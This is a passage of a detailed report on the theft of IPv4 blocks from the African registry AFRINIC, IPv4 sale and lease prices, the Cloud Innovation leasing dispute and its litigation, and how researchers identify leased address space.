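Guilmette estimated in 2019 that the blocks he had documented were worth more than $50 million, and the Daily Monitor reported $54 million. Krebs on Security gave the market price at the time as $15 to $25 an address. At those prices, all the addresses in the audit would have been worth $63 million to $104 million. The earlier estimates were lower at least partly because the audit had not yet established the total.

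In October 2021, the Associated Press still valued 4 million addresses at "more than $50 million", although its own price range of $20 to $30 per address implies $80 million to $120 million. None of these figures shows what the sellers earned, because some of the blocks changed hands years earlier, when addresses were cheaper, and sellers with doubtful title may have had to accept less.

### Who used the blocks

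The clearest link to spam involves the ITC blocks. In 2013 Spamhaus began tracking large volumes of spam from them, and it traced the advertised domains to Adconion, the marketing company whose executives later faced criminal charges in the United States over spam from hijacked addresses. The link doesn't show that Adconion knew how ITC had become the registered holder of the blocks.

The evidence about LogicWeb's block is weaker. In a comment under the Krebs on Security article, Brian Krebs pointed out that LogicWeb had passed parts of the block to a company he had mentioned in a story about someone who apparently tricked AT&T into giving up mobile addresses. The four ranges he listed contain 7,424 addresses, less than 3% of the block. The company's link to that other scheme also isn't evidence of what the company did with these addresses.

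Suderman and colleagues found that many of the disputed IP addresses hosted gambling and pornography sites with nonsensical web addresses, aimed at users in China. Such sites are illegal there, but hosting them is different from sending spam or spreading malware.

In January 2020 Guilmette wrote that "various online criminal enterprises" were still using addresses stolen from the pool, but he gave no examples in that message. He also reported that a small hosting provider run from India had begun announcing Cape Town's /16. The announcement shows that somebody was using the city's addresses, but not what they were used for. For most of the 4.17 million addresses, the published evidence shows only that someone registered, sold or announced them. Spammers were certainly among the users, but their share is unknown.

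### The police complaint and Byaruhanga's silence

AFRINIC reported the matter to the Mauritian police on 10 December 2019. A police official told the Daily Monitor that the complaint alleged a breach of the country's computer crime law and named only Byaruhanga. Almost two years later, the police did not respond when the Associated Press asked whether they had sought to question him. No charge, trial or verdict seems to have become public by December 2026.

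Byaruhanga's account is also missing. He did not respond to Krebs on Security, and the Daily Monitor could not get a comment from him after his return to Kampala. The Associated Press (AP) could not locate him in 2021. His former chief executive, Adiel Akplogan, told the AP that he had not known about the alleged thefts at the time and didn't know how Byaruhanga had carried them out.

AFRINIC was slow to act on warnings. In September 2019, six months after the court order, it publicly honoured Byaruhanga for 15 years of service, according to BTW Media, an outlet often critical of the registry. He resigned in October but was still working out his notice in early December. Guilmette wrote in *Massive prefix theft in AFRINIC* (2019), a thread on a RIPE mailing list, that he didn't know whether Byaruhanga could still edit the database. Guilmette also complained that nobody from AFRINIC had ever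 contacted him, despite his years of research.

### Recovered blocks and disappointed buyers

By February 2020 AFRINIC had taken back all the pool blocks registered under the names of ITC, Link Data Group and Cape of Good Hope Bank. It quarantined them for at least 12 months before they could return to the pool. But a registry can't remove a route from other networks' routers, and Guilmette found that parts of the reclaimed space were still being announced in January.

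The legacy blocks took longer. Guilmette had doubted that AFRINIC had backups old enough to restore the original contacts, but AFRINIC reversed some of the changes using database logs, historical records from ARIN and other sources. When a holder did not reply to a request to update its details, AFRINIC reversed the suspicious edits and locked the record until the legitimate holder came forward.

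Some successors recovered their space. Nedbank proved its claim to blocks registered to older banks, and Cape Town's /16 was back in the city's name by November 2020. Where several parties claimed a block, AFRINIC locked it and waited for them or a court to settle the dispute. The claimants to three /16s registered to the retailer Wooltru reached an agreement, but the dispute over a /16 registered to South Africa's Atomic Energy Board was still open when the audit appeared.

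Buyers could have been honest, because the official registry would have listed the seller as the holder. AFRINIC received copies of some sale documents, which show that a sale took place, but a buyer who knew the addresses were stolen could have produced the same papers. AFRINIC argued that even good paperwork made no difference, since nobody could become the rightful holder of "stolen" addresses by buying them.

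The companies Afri Holdings and Netstyle A. and the businessman Elad Cohen challenged AFRINIC in the Supreme Court of Mauritius. They asked the court to restore the reclaimed addresses and stop AFRINIC from recovering or correcting any more. Their application was still pending in January 2021, and AFRINIC expected that it might have to extend the quarantine as a result.

In October 2021, at least 675,000 addresses remained in dispute, according to Suderman and colleagues, and Guilmette calculated that 1.2 million stolen addresses were still in use. By then AFRINIC was fighting a separate lawsuit over addresses it had issued to a holder that was leasing them out abroad.

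### New controls at AFRINIC

AFRINIC now requires a senior employee to review every membership and address request before it issues an invoice. Staff must authenticate database changes with personal cryptographic keys, and a change that exceeds their normal privileges needs a manager's approval and goes to the database manager. Software also compares the internal membership system with the public registry every day. This should expose a block added to only one of them, but an insider who can edit both could still make them match.

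When someone asks to change a legacy record, AFRINIC employees now check who is asking, when the email domain was registered and, where possible, the company register. The domain check would have helped against the changes made between 2012 and 2015. AFRINIC also opened an independently hosted channel for whistleblowers in June 2020.

BTW Media argues that a second approval offers little protection if the reviewer relies on a senior colleague's explanation of the case. The risk is greater with old address space, because the person who best remembers a block's history may be the one asking to change its record.

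## What IPv4 addresses cost to buy and to rent

The blocks stolen at AFRINIC were valuable because IPv4 addresses have a market price. Registries can rarely supply addresses quickly. In September 2025, 901 accounts were waiting for RIPE NCC to give them one /24 each, and the first in the queue had been waiting for 547 days, according to RIPE NCC's *Member Update* (2025). Anyone who needs addresses sooner has to buy or rent them from an existing holder.

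### How a transfer works

Legally, RIPE NCC doesn't treat addresses as property. RIPE NCC's *The State of IPv4 and the Evolving Transfer Landscape* (2025) explains that a holder has a right to the registration, which brings with it the exclusive right to use the block and to transfer it. RIPE NCC's *How to Get IP Addresses for Your Network* (2024) describes the usual sequence of a sale:

1. The buyer finds a seller, often through a broker, and they agree on a price.
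2. The buyer joins RIPE NCC if it isn't already a member. In 2025 this cost €1,000, plus €1,800 a year.
3. The seller asks RIPE NCC to transfer the block.
4. RIPE NCC checks that the request comes from the legitimate holder and complies with its policies and with sanctions.
5. RIPE NCC enters the buyer as the new holder.

RIPE NCC receives no share of the price when an IPv4 block is sold. The buyer has to keep the block for 24 months before reselling it, a rule meant to discourage speculation.

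ARIN treats a sale as a return of the block followed by a new allocation, so its records show the date of the sale. The other registries keep the original allocation date, according to Geoff Huston, APNIC's chief scientist. In their records, a block that was transferred last month can therefore look as if the same organisation has held it for 20 years.

### How a lease works

In a lease, the registered holder stays the same, and the tenant pays the holder directly or through a broker. Li and colleagues point out that the lessor and tenant don't provide transit to each other, so the lessor may never see the tenant's traffic. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2025), many lessors are internet providers with address space they no longer need, and several companies now pay to lease it.

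Transferring purchased addresses typically takes weeks, whereas a lease can start almost at once and last as little as a month (Degen 2025, *IP leasing*). The tenant doesn't have to join a registry, and some brokers also announce the block and manage its ROAs.

The holder can add the tenant to the registry's database, but these entries often don't identify the block's actual user, according to *Discussion: IPv4 leasing transparency in the RIPE Database*, a message to a RIPE mailing list. Abuse complaints then go to a lessor who may have no control over the machines. A government official interviewed for RIPE NCC's 2025 report disapproved of leasing for this reason, especially when a block passes through several lessors.

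RIPE policy also allows temporary transfers, in which the registry changes the registered holder for a limited time. They serve much the same purpose as a lease, but a lease leaves the original holder's name on the record.

### From Nortel to the peak

In March 2011, weeks after IANA had handed out its last free addresses, the bankrupt Canadian equipment maker Nortel agreed to sell 666,624 legacy addresses to Microsoft for $7.5 million, or $11.25 each. The Internet Governance Project's *Nortel, in bankruptcy, sells IPv4 address block for $7.5 million* predicted that prices would rise, but they did not do so for several years.

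The best long series also comes from Huston, who used sales published by the broker IPv4.Global:

| Period | Price per address |
|---|---|
| Before 2016 | Just under $10 |
| 2019 to mid-2020 | $20 to $25 |
| End of 2021 | $45 to $60 |
| End of 2022 | $40 to $60 |
| End of 2023 | $26 to $40 |
| December 2025 to early January 2026 | $22 on average |

Most of the rise came in a single year, when the price went from about $27 at the end of 2020 to about $55 in December 2021, according to APNIC's *IPv4 Address Markets*. RIPE NCC's 2025 report puts the peak a year later, at the end of 2022, but Huston's data show the average already falling during that year. The RIPE NCC report, based on interviews from 2024, also predicted that small and medium-sized blocks would stay at around €30 an address, but they did not.

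### The fall of 2025 and the partial recovery

Large blocks lost the most value. In late 2023 they sold for about $52 an address and small blocks for about $36, according to Ipregistry's *The IPv4 Market at Mid-2026* (2026). (Huston's range for the end of that year goes up to only $40, perhaps because large blocks often sell privately.) By mid-2024 both sold for about $33. IPv4.Global reported in CircleID's *IPv4 Market Enters 2026 with Softer Prices but Durable Demand* (2026) that the price per address in blocks of /16 and larger then fell from the low $20s in March 2025 to just under $10 in February 2026.

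Prices for small blocks fell less than prices for large ones. Blocks between a /22 and a /24 went from just above $30 per address in April 2025 to the low $20s in early 2026, according to CircleID's *IPv4 Market Shows Early Signs of Stabilization Amid Persistent Demand* (2026). Many more buyers can use a /24 (256 addresses) than a /16 (65,536). Small blocks also cost more per address to sell, because the paperwork and blocklist checks take time whatever the block's size, according to CircleID's *IPv4 Market in H1 2026* (2026).

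Prices began to recover in March 2026. By the middle of the year, large blocks with a clean history were selling for $13 to $16 an address and small ones for $18 to $24, according to Ipregistry. IPv4.Global's *IPv4 Pricing Data* describes further rises through the summer and says prices "continued to inch higher" in October. A rival marketplace, IPv4Center, recorded little change between May and August. Its average went from $19.16 to $19.13 for ARIN space and from $20.24 to $21.03 for RIPE space. A /24 probably cost between $20 and $25 an address in late 2026.

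### Why the figures conflict

Almost all of these prices come from brokers, who have an interest in persuading people to trade. In July, for example, IPv4.Global warned buyers that supply was tightening. The economist George notes that nobody collects official price data. Registries publish transfers but not prices, so even Huston's series depends on one broker's sales.

Some broker reports contradict themselves. IPv4Center's automatically generated *IPv4 Market Report — May 2026* (Akdeniz, 2026) gives the price of a /24 as $5,010 in one place and $8,960 to $11,520 in another. It also puts the fall in prices over the previous year at 32.3%, yet IPv4Center's *IPv4 Market Report — August 2026* (2026) called a 21% fall the sharpest annual decline the company had tracked in this cycle.

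Ipregistry cites an average price of $20.04 an address for 596 sales in the first half of 2026. But those sales covered 5,016,064 addresses and were worth an estimated $58.5 million, which works out to $11.66 an address. The higher figure is probably an average across deals, so a small sale counts as much as a large one. That makes it a better guide for someone buying a /24, but it overstates what a typical address sold for.

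Claims about volume can at least be checked against registry data. Ipregistry reports that a record 58.1 million addresses were transferred in 2025, but Huston counted about 33 million in the registries' own logs and found that volume had peaked in 2022. Huston's count is safer to use because he explains how he handled the differences between registries.

Leases are harder to count. About 29,700 blocks had a different origin network at the end of 2025 than at the start, and only about 7% of such changes matched a recorded transfer. Some of the rest must have been leases, but networks also change a block's origin for many other reasons.

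### What renting costs

In 2026 broker listings, a /24 rents for about $0.38 to $0.50 per address per month. Ipregistry and Akdeniz also give an estimate of $0.59. The chief executive of the leasing company IPXO wrote in CircleID's *IPv4 Buying and Leasing in 2026* (2026) that average rents had fallen by roughly 10 to 15% in a year. But Ipregistry found that rents had barely changed through 2025.

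In September 2020 a /24 rented for $0.35 to $0.59 an address, according to CircleID's *Leasing vs Buying IPv4 Addresses* (2021). Rents are close to that level six years later, although sale prices more than doubled in between and then fell back.

RIPE NCC's research from spring 2024 found higher rents of €1,500 to €5,000 a year for a /24, or €0.49 to €1.63 per address per month, though some of those prices may have included an internet connection.

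Few outsiders can check any of this. Degen surveyed 17 brokers, 15 of which offered leasing, but only two approved the researchers' registration and let them see which blocks were available.

### Fifty months of rent, or one

Take a /24 that costs $20 an address to buy and $0.40 an address a month to rent. The purchase price is 256 × $20 = $5,120, and the monthly rent is 256 × $0.40 = $102.40. Dividing one by the other gives the point at which the tenant has paid as much as the buyer:

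$5,120 / $102.40 = 50 months

| Time in use | Buy | Rent |
|---|---|---|
| One month | $5,120 | $102.40 |
| One year | $5,120 | $1,228.80 |
| 50 months | $5,120 | $5,120 |

The size of the block cancels out, so the result depends only on the two prices. At a rent of $0.59, it drops to 34 months. In early 2025, when addresses cost more, Degen estimated five to seven years.

This comparison overstates the cost of buying a little, because the buyer can sell the block at the end. The buyer's actual cost is the fees plus any fall in the block's value. A company that expects to send legitimate mail for ten years may well do better to buy.

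Someone who expects to be blocked within a month can rent a /24 for that month at 2% of the purchase price. The $5,120 needed to buy one /24 would rent 50 different ones for a month each. A buyer in RIPE NCC's region also can't resell the block for two years, and by then it may have a bad reputation.

Estimates of how much a bad reputation lowers a block's price vary widely. Akdeniz suggests that a Spamhaus listing cuts a block's value by 20 to 40%, which for this /24 would be $1,024 to $2,048. Ipregistry reports a premium of 10 to 15% for blocks with a clean history. Degen found no clear connection between price and blocklist status, though he had limited data and the combined blocklists he used covered almost a quarter of all IPv4 addresses.

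If Akdeniz is right, a tenant who gets a block listed in the first month costs the lessor 10 to 20 times the rent. A careful lessor would then have good reason to reject short-term tenants with no track record, or to charge them more than the advertised price. If a listing barely affects the block's value, lessors have little financial reason to care.

### Why prices fell

Huston attributes the fall in prices to the largest buyers leaving the market. Amazon had been buying addresses for its cloud customers, and he supposes that the early price rises led it to stock up on all it expected to need. Once Amazon and the other big data-centre companies had enough, the remaining buyers were too small to support the price. This fits the evidence well. In December 2024 Amazon began announcing about 81 million addresses it had acquired earlier, and prices fell most steeply for the large blocks that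 such companies buy.

Brokers attribute the fall in prices more to a charge that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced in *New – AWS Public IPv4 Address Charge*. Since February 2024, AWS customers have paid $0.005 an hour for each public IPv4 address, or $43.80 a year, which is more than twice what it now costs to buy one. According to Ipregistry, the charge pushed large numbers of idle and hoarded addresses back toward the market. It may have deepened the fall, but it can't have started it, because prices had already been declining for two years.

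The charge also increased demand for leases. Du and colleagues describe customers who rent a block and bring it to their cloud provider to avoid the charge. At $0.40 a month, a rented address costs $4.80 a year.

The growing number of lessors explains the fall in rents better than it explains the fall in sale prices. IPXO's chief executive argues that when sale prices drop, some holders lease out their blocks instead of selling them, and the extra supply lowers rents a quarter or two later. Leasing also keeps those addresses off the sale market, which should support sale prices. But cheap leases give potential buyers an alternative, which could push sale prices down.

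### What cheap addresses do to the case for hijacking

A spammer who needs a few /24s for a month at a time now has little financial reason to hijack them, because renting costs about $100 a block. The tenant also has the holder's permission, so the transit provider has no reason to object to the announcement.

Hijacking saves more money for someone who changes blocks quickly or uses many addresses. The suspected hijackers in the 2015 SpamTracer study took almost five new blocks a day, mostly /24s. If they had rented them with a minimum lease of one month, they would have paid for about 150 blocks a month, or $15,360 at $0.40 per address. At the same price, the 500,000 or so addresses in the Adconion case would cost about $200,000 a month to rent.

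Lower prices also reduce the reward for stealing a block to sell it. At $50 an address, a /16 was worth about $3.3 million. At $10, the low point of early 2026, it was worth about $655,000, still many times what a hijacker would pay for an expired domain.

A hijacker also avoids dealing with a lessor, who may ask for identification and can end the lease when complaints arrive. Most of the brokers Degen approached wanted some proof of the applicant's identity, such as an AS number or company registration records, and a lower rent doesn't help a spammer who can't provide it.

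## The dispute over leasing African addresses abroad

Cloud Innovation, a company in the Seychelles, got its addresses from AFRINIC by applying for them openly, unlike the buyers of blocks stolen from the registry. It then leased most of them to users outside Africa. AFRINIC says it issued the addresses for use in its own region, and it has been trying to take them back since 2020. The company has gone to court to keep them. No court has decided whether an AFRINIC member may lease its addresses abroad.

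Cloud Innovation's owner is Lu Heng, an entrepreneur who lives mainly in Hong Kong. He also runs the address business Larus and an advocacy group called the Number Resource Society, according to the Internet Governance Project's *Has the Supreme Court of Mauritius Resolved AfriNIC's Governance Turmoil* (2025). AFRINIC issued the company four blocks, listed by Curran (2021), in *AFRINIC And The Stability Of The Internet Number Registry System*:

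| Issued | Block | Addresses |
|---|---|---|
| 24 July 2013 | 154.80.0.0/12 | 1,048,576 |
| 1 December 2014 | 45.192.0.0/12 | 1,048,576 |
| 22 December 2015 | 156.224.0.0/11 | 2,097,152 |
| 16 September 2016 | 154.192.0.0/11 | 2,097,152 |
| **Total** | | **6,291,456** |

That is nearly ten times what AFRINIC had left to give out in August 2026. An Associated Press investigation, published in the Taipei Times (2021), valued the addresses at about $150 million. At mid-2026 prices for large blocks, they would be worth $82 million to $101 million.

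Curran, who runs ARIN, reported that the overwhelming majority of the addresses had not been used in Africa. In some cases a South African provider announced a whole block while Cloud Innovation announced smaller pieces of it from Hong Kong and the United States. Most of the traffic followed those more specific routes, so the South African announcement had little effect.

A newer measurement gives a similar result. Emmanuel Vitus, a critic of Cloud Innovation, reports in CircleID's *More Than 80% of AfriNIC Addresses Detected Outside Africa* that IPinfo detected 461,393 AFRINIC addresses outside the region on 24 October 2026, and that 375,808 of them (81%) were the company's. Those are only 6% of the company's addresses, so the figure doesn't show where the rest are used. Vitus also says it doesn't prove a breach of contract.

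### AFRINIC's argument

AFRINIC treats addresses as a shared resource that it manages for Africa. Under its contract with members, the registration service agreement, nobody owns them, and its bylaws give it the task of helping the internet grow in the region. These terms alone don't rule out leasing abroad, because a company can have a right to use something anywhere without owning it.

The second premise is that members must use addresses for the purpose they gave when applying. AFRINIC compares itself to a community land manager who grants a plot for a hotel serving the African market and later finds a shopping centre there. The agreement requires members to report any change to the information they submitted and to answer AFRINIC's questions in full. AFRINIC also contends that members must use all their addresses in Africa because no policy expressly allows leasing or use outside the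 region.

AFRINIC claims the power to end the agreement and recover the addresses if a member breaks the terms and doesn't fix the breach. Curran thought AFRINIC appeared to be within its rights. His opinion is informed, but ARIN also relies on being able to enforce such agreements.

AFRINIC's case is weakest where it infers a ban from the silence of its rules. It could have clearly banned leasing or use abroad, and it is hard to see why a member should lose addresses worth tens of millions of dollars under a rule the registry never spelled out. The argument about the stated purpose is stronger because it doesn't depend on a general ban. If a company promised a particular use and did something else, AFRINIC can point to the promise.

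### Cloud Innovation's answer

Lu denies that a registry has any say over where people use addresses. "They're just bookkeepers", he told the Associated Press. In his November 2026 essay *IP for Africa, Not Africa for AFRINIC*, he argues that an address is a number that belongs to no continent, and that it works only because every network accepts that only one network uses it.

This fairly describes what the routing system needs from a registry, but it leaves out how Cloud Innovation got its addresses. AFRINIC charged fees far below the market price and asked applicants to justify their needs, which a registry that only kept records would have had no reason to do. CircleID's *Africa Is Not a Digital Quarry* similarly objects that Lu's theory draws attention away from the contracts and case files.

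The company also argues that its agreement does not limit leasing or use abroad. The Associated Press found no explicit ban on geographical outsiders in AFRINIC's bylaws. However, AFRINIC's policy for rationing its last IPv4 addresses says that any use outside the region should solely support connectivity back to it. The company's defenders say this rule applies only to blocks issued after rationing began, which would exclude all four of Cloud Innovation's.

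A consultant to the company argued in *An update on the AfriNIC situation* that AFRINIC approves leasing every day, because internet providers routinely supply addresses to paying customers. The consultant acknowledged that most providers also sell those customers a connection but said no AFRINIC rule requires it. AFRINIC's admission criteria weaken this comparison because they include providing services and having network infrastructure in the region, which an ordinary African internet provider does. The two sides also dispute whether a member has to keep meeting those criteria after receiving its addresses.

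Lu also says that other registries routinely allocate addresses for use outside their regions. ARIN's rules now expressly allow members to use addresses abroad, though ARIN added that provision only after some members had trouble getting such use counted towards new requests. The change shows that use across regions can be legitimate and that a registry can settle the question by writing a rule.

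In 2013 another of Lu's companies, Outside Heaven, asked ARIN for more than a million addresses. Curran says that ARIN refused mainly because Lu repeatedly withheld information and what he did provide was misleading and inconsistent. Lu also had no meaningful business in ARIN's region and intended to use the addresses elsewhere.

### What Lu told AFRINIC

The best evidence for Cloud Innovation comes from emails that the Associated Press obtained. In his first request, in 2013, Lu told AFRINIC that his customers would be in China. He said he needed the addresses for virtual private networks, which would let people there get around the government's blocks on sites such as Facebook and YouTube. If AFRINIC approved that request knowing this, it can't fairly complain that the customers for the first block were in China.

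But the first block is only a sixth of the total. Lu said that by 2016 and 2017 the company had left the private-network business and moved into leasing, the kind of change the agreement required it to report. In 2021 AFRINIC's chief executive, Eddy Kayihura, wrote to the company that its blocks were not serving the region, "contrary to the justification provided".

The public can't compare that statement with the applications. Lu wouldn't discuss his justifications, and neither would Kayihura or the two previous chief executives. Alan Barrett, one of those two, said only that AFRINIC had followed all appropriate procedures.

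The type of case also depends on whether Cloud Innovation's applications were truthful. If they were, the company is an ordinary lessor that may have broken its contract later. If they were deliberately false, it obtained the blocks by deceiving the registry, which is registration fraud. Curran said the Mauritian court should consider whether fraud had occurred, but no court has found any. Either way, the tenants aren't hijackers, because they announce the addresses with the registered holder's permission.

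### Whether AFRINIC should try again

The Internet Governance Project, an academic research group, treats the dispute mainly as an economic problem. In August 2021 it wrote that AFRINIC was giving out addresses for much less than their market value while trying to keep them within its region. As prices rose, anyone who could move addresses out of the region stood to make a large profit.

In a November 2025 analysis, the Internet Governance Project blamed both sides. It called Cloud Innovation's legal tactics "unethical and excessive" but thought AFRINIC had been just as destructive in trying to put a company out of business to enforce a territorial limit. It strongly opposed any new attempt to recover the addresses, arguing that this would restart the lawsuits and that AFRINIC couldn't fully reuse the addresses for some time because other networks had used them for so long.

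The warning about lawsuits is persuasive, given how the first attempt went. The point about reuse is weaker. After the insider thefts, AFRINIC quarantined the blocks it recovered for at least a year, and a similar delay wouldn't make 6.3 million addresses worthless to a registry with so few left.

Defenders of AFRINIC reject the economic framing. CircleID's *China, AFRINIC and the Dangerous Precedent That Could Destabilize the Global Internet* describes the registry's role as "conditional stewardship", in which holders have rights only as long as they meet their obligations. In a mailing-list message, *AFRINIC Communiqué*, Frediani (2026) argued that members signed a contract and must follow the policies whether or not they think them fair, and that anyone who wants different rules should use the process for changing them. That is a good answer to someone who merely dislikes a rule, but it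 does little to settle this dispute because the two sides disagree about whether the rule exists.

AFRINIC's newest policy, which its board ratified on 4 February 2026, stops holders from transferring AFRINIC-issued addresses out of the region, but it doesn't settle the dispute over leasing. A lease leaves the registered holder unchanged, so a ban on transfers doesn't obviously cover it. The policy may even encourage leasing, because holders can't sell their addresses to customers outside the region. Another company, Skyconnect, is challenging the ratification in court.

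### From a registry audit to frozen accounts

AFRINIC's questions arose from an audit of its records. On 23 June 2020 it sent Cloud Innovation a letter listing alleged breaches of the agreement. The company replied within three weeks. On 10 March 2021 AFRINIC gave the company 30 days to fix the alleged breaches or explain why it should keep its membership. Cloud Innovation obtained a temporary injunction from the Supreme Court of Mauritius.

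The court set the injunction aside on 7 July. The next day, AFRINIC's board voted unanimously to end Cloud Innovation's membership, with a 90-day grace period before AFRINIC removed the addresses from its records. Cloud Innovation appealed and got another temporary order, and on 15 July AFRINIC agreed to restore the membership until the appeal was over.

Eight days later the company persuaded a judge to freeze up to $50 million in AFRINIC's bank accounts. The registry had less than that, so the order froze all its money and it couldn't pay its staff, according to *Africa's internet gatekeeper battles litigation siege as recovery falters* (2026). A mutual assistance fund set up by the five regional registries helped keep it running. In September the court rejected the company's request to seize AFRINIC's 6.9 million unused addresses. On 15 October it declared the freeze void, 12 weeks after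 it began.

AFRINIC tried again to end Cloud Innovation's membership, effective 31 December 2021, but the company obtained a new injunction on 3 December. Cloud Innovation lost its original appeal in February 2022, but AFRINIC still couldn't take the addresses back because the December order remained in force. AFRINIC's *Court Cases*, which runs to June 2026, lists the December case as ongoing.

### Receivership and two elections

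AFRINIC was vulnerable partly because, although it serves a continent, it is a company under Mauritian law with no international immunity, as Tanaka (2026) points out in a report for the Geneva Graduate Institute. Any member that can afford lawyers can take its disputes to the Mauritian courts.

By 2022 AFRINIC no longer had enough directors for a working board, and court orders obtained by companies that AFRINIC associates with Cloud Innovation made the problem harder to solve. In March 2023 Cloud Innovation, which AFRINIC had tried to expel, asked the court to appoint a receiver, an outsider who runs a company under the court's supervision. The court appointed one on 12 September 2023, and an appeal failed in October 2024.

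The receiver's main task was to hold an election for a new board. Shortly before the vote in June 2025, ICANN, which oversees the global systems of addresses and domain names, raised concerns about the election's fairness. One concern was that Mauritius's company register had begun to list Cloud Innovation as a "registered member" of AFRINIC. A registered member has rights under company law that could give it a direct role in governing the registry, while ordinary members, called resource members, hold addresses and vote for the board.

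ICANN asked the court to order a new nominations committee. On 19 June the judge ruled that ICANN had no standing to apply and let the election go ahead. The election was annulled amid allegations of fraud and misuse of powers of attorney, which let one person vote for another (CircleID, *ICANN warns of governance crisis at AFRINIC amid allegations and legal challenges*, 2025).

On 9 July Cloud Innovation petitioned the court to dissolve AFRINIC under a liquidator. AFRINIC's *Communiqué* (2025) says that Cloud Innovation wanted to choose the liquidator itself. Cloud Innovation argued that a court-supervised handover would protect the networks that depend on the registry. The *AFRINIC update for stakeholders* (2025) from ISPA, the South African internet providers' association, says that nine days after the petition the prime minister of Mauritius announced an investigation of AFRINIC as a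 "declared company". The investigation was to focus on the petition and on how AFRINIC had ended up in receivership.

Cloud Innovation asked the court to stop a second election, but the court refused. AFRINIC's members elected a new board in September 2025, and all eight candidates endorsed by the South African association won. The receiver remains in place alongside the board. He applied in October 2025 to end his appointment, but AFRINIC's list shows no decision.

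ICANN's part in the recovery has also drawn criticism. It signed an agreement with Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments that later proposed a council of regulators with supervisory powers over AFRINIC. The Internet Governance Project objected that the council would put politicians above a board that members had just elected. ICANN distanced itself from the proposal.

The news article *Africa's internet gatekeeper battles litigation siege as recovery falters* reported in March 2026 that Cloud Innovation had filed more than 25 cases against AFRINIC. The same figure appears in an AFRINIC explainer whose chronology ends in 2022, so it is probably out of date. AFRINIC's list of legal actions to June 2026 contains more than 50 entries brought by the company, though many are applications and appeals within the same few disputes. The entries include a claim for $1.8 billion in compensation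 and an $80 million defamation claim.

### What the courts decided, and what the parties reported

Several of these rulings dealt with narrow questions, and the parties have often described them as broader victories:

| Date | What the court did | How a party described it |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Found that Cloud Innovation was not acting vexatiously in one application | Lu: a ruling in the company's favour |
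| 11 June 2025 | Ordered a correction to a register of members | Cloud Innovation: recognition as a member under company law |
| 19 June 2025 | Found that ICANN had no standing and let the election proceed | ICANN: a successful ruling on Cloud Innovation's status |
| 14 May 2026 | Made a temporary order against Cloud Innovation | AFRINIC: confirmation of the legal position on leasing |

Lu (2022) told RIPE NCC members about the first of these in *Update on ruling by Supreme Court of Mauritius*. In the same judgment, the judge wrote that no court decision had yet settled the issues in the case. The ruling allowed the company to continue its lawsuit but did not address who should win.

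ICANN's description of the 19 June ruling had some basis. AFRINIC and its receiver had volunteered in court to publish a statement on Cloud Innovation's status, and the judge accepted that this would meet two of ICANN's three requests. In that statement, AFRINIC disputed that ICANN had won anything and declared that the confusion over the company's status was over "for good".

AFRINIC and Cloud Innovation both rely on the order of 11 June 2025 but read it in opposite ways. AFRINIC had brought the case to correct what it called a wrongful classification, and it then cited the order to show that the receiver was having Cloud Innovation's name removed from the company register. Nkosi (2026), in *Cloud Innovation and AFRINIC dispute membership entry on Mauritius register*, reports that the order directed officials to add Cloud Innovation as a member, under the section of the Companies Act that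 deals with such registers.

That wording favours Cloud Innovation. AFRINIC replies that the order must be read with the ruling eight days later, in which the judge described the company as simply a resource member. In May 2026 AFRINIC was considering whether to ask the court which register it meant.

Cloud Innovation moved to enforce the order on 2 October 2026. An official extract dated 28 October lists it as a member from 9 October, according to *Cloud Innovation says Mauritius register lists it as AFRINIC member* (Williams, 2026). The receiver served a legal notice the next day demanding its removal. No published ruling seems to have settled the conflict by early December. A ruling would affect who governs AFRINIC but wouldn't decide whether the company may lease its addresses abroad.

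The order of 14 May 2026 comes closest to that question. AFRINIC obtained this temporary order against Cloud Innovation in response to a Larus statement that, according to AFRINIC (2026), wrongly said the Supreme Court had authorised leasing. The lack of court approval doesn't amount to a ban on leasing, and a temporary order doesn't finally decide a case. AFRINIC's announcement left room for a competent court to rule on leasing later. Cloud Innovation applied on 11 June to have the order suspended, changed or lifted, and AFRINIC's list gives no outcome.

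On the same day in May, the court allowed ICANN, which opposes the winding-up case, to join it. CircleID's *The February Case That Could End Africa's Internet Registry*, also by Vitus, reports that the court later reinstated the petition over AFRINIC's and ICANN's objections, after Cloud Innovation's lawyer explained an earlier absence. An unnamed judge told Vitus to expect a hearing in February 2027, but Vitus found no published order setting the date.

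### Evidence of abuse on the leased blocks

AFRINIC's complaint is about where people use the addresses and for what purpose, not whether they use them for spam or malware. The most direct evidence comes from the Associated Press, which found several pornography and gambling sites aimed at Chinese users on addresses Lu obtained from AFRINIC. Like the similar sites on the stolen blocks, these aren't evidence of spam or phishing, and several is a very small number among 6.3 million addresses.

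The article also says that spammers and scammers have benefited from diverted African addresses. These include both the blocks stolen from AFRINIC and Lu's blocks, and the article doesn't say how much of the abuse came from each.

Lu said that such sites were a tiny share of those on his addresses and that his company had strict rules against child sexual abuse material and terrorist content. He gave no figures for that share, and even one address in a thousand would be about 6,300 addresses. He also said that the company didn't actively police the millions of sites its tenants hosted, but immediately forwarded all actionable complaints of illegal activity to law enforcement. That may be reasonable for serious crimes, but it does little for someone receiving spam, who needs the lessor or the host to act quickly against the sender.

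AFRINIC seems to have raised the issue with Cloud Innovation at least once. In 2026 the company asked the registry what legal basis it had for a 2021 demand about monitoring websites, and for any refusal to identify the addresses concerned. If AFRINIC did refuse, the company would have had trouble finding the tenants responsible.

The struggle for control of AFRINIC may have created a more direct risk of abuse. Some members told the registry that a self-described investor had offered them $3,000 for their login details, apparently to buy their votes in board elections. AFRINIC warned that the same login let its holder manage the member's address blocks, so a buyer could tamper with the records and steal the blocks. AFRINIC didn't name the investor. The Internet Governance Project says that Lu's Number Resource Society sometimes bought votes, but that doesn't show it was behind these offers.

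Even a complete victory for AFRINIC might do little to reduce spam. Taking back the blocks would cut off honest and abusive tenants alike, and the abusive ones could lease addresses elsewhere. A rule that addresses must be used in Africa also wouldn't stop a spammer whose servers are there.

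## How much abuse comes from leased addresses

A spammer can rent a /24 for about $100 a month. It is hard to tell how many do, because the registries don't record most leases, so anyone measuring abuse on leased space has to work out which blocks are leased. In *Discussion: IPv4 leasing transparency in the RIPE Database*, James Kennedy looked up 50 leased blocks and found abuse contacts for only 26% of them. More than half of the entries did not identify who was operating the addresses.

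### How researchers find leases

Du and colleagues define a lease as an arrangement in which an organisation supplies addresses but no internet connection. An ordinary customer gets both from the same provider, so the two networks usually have a visible business relationship. A tenant's network usually has no such link to the holder. The method looks for this missing link in registration data from 1 April 2024 and routing data from the first half of that month:

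1. Sort the registered blocks into trees. At the top of each tree is a block that a registry gave to a holder, and at the bottom are the smallest pieces that the holder has registered to others. Leave out legacy space and anything smaller than a /24.
2. Find the AS numbers that belong to the holder of the top block.
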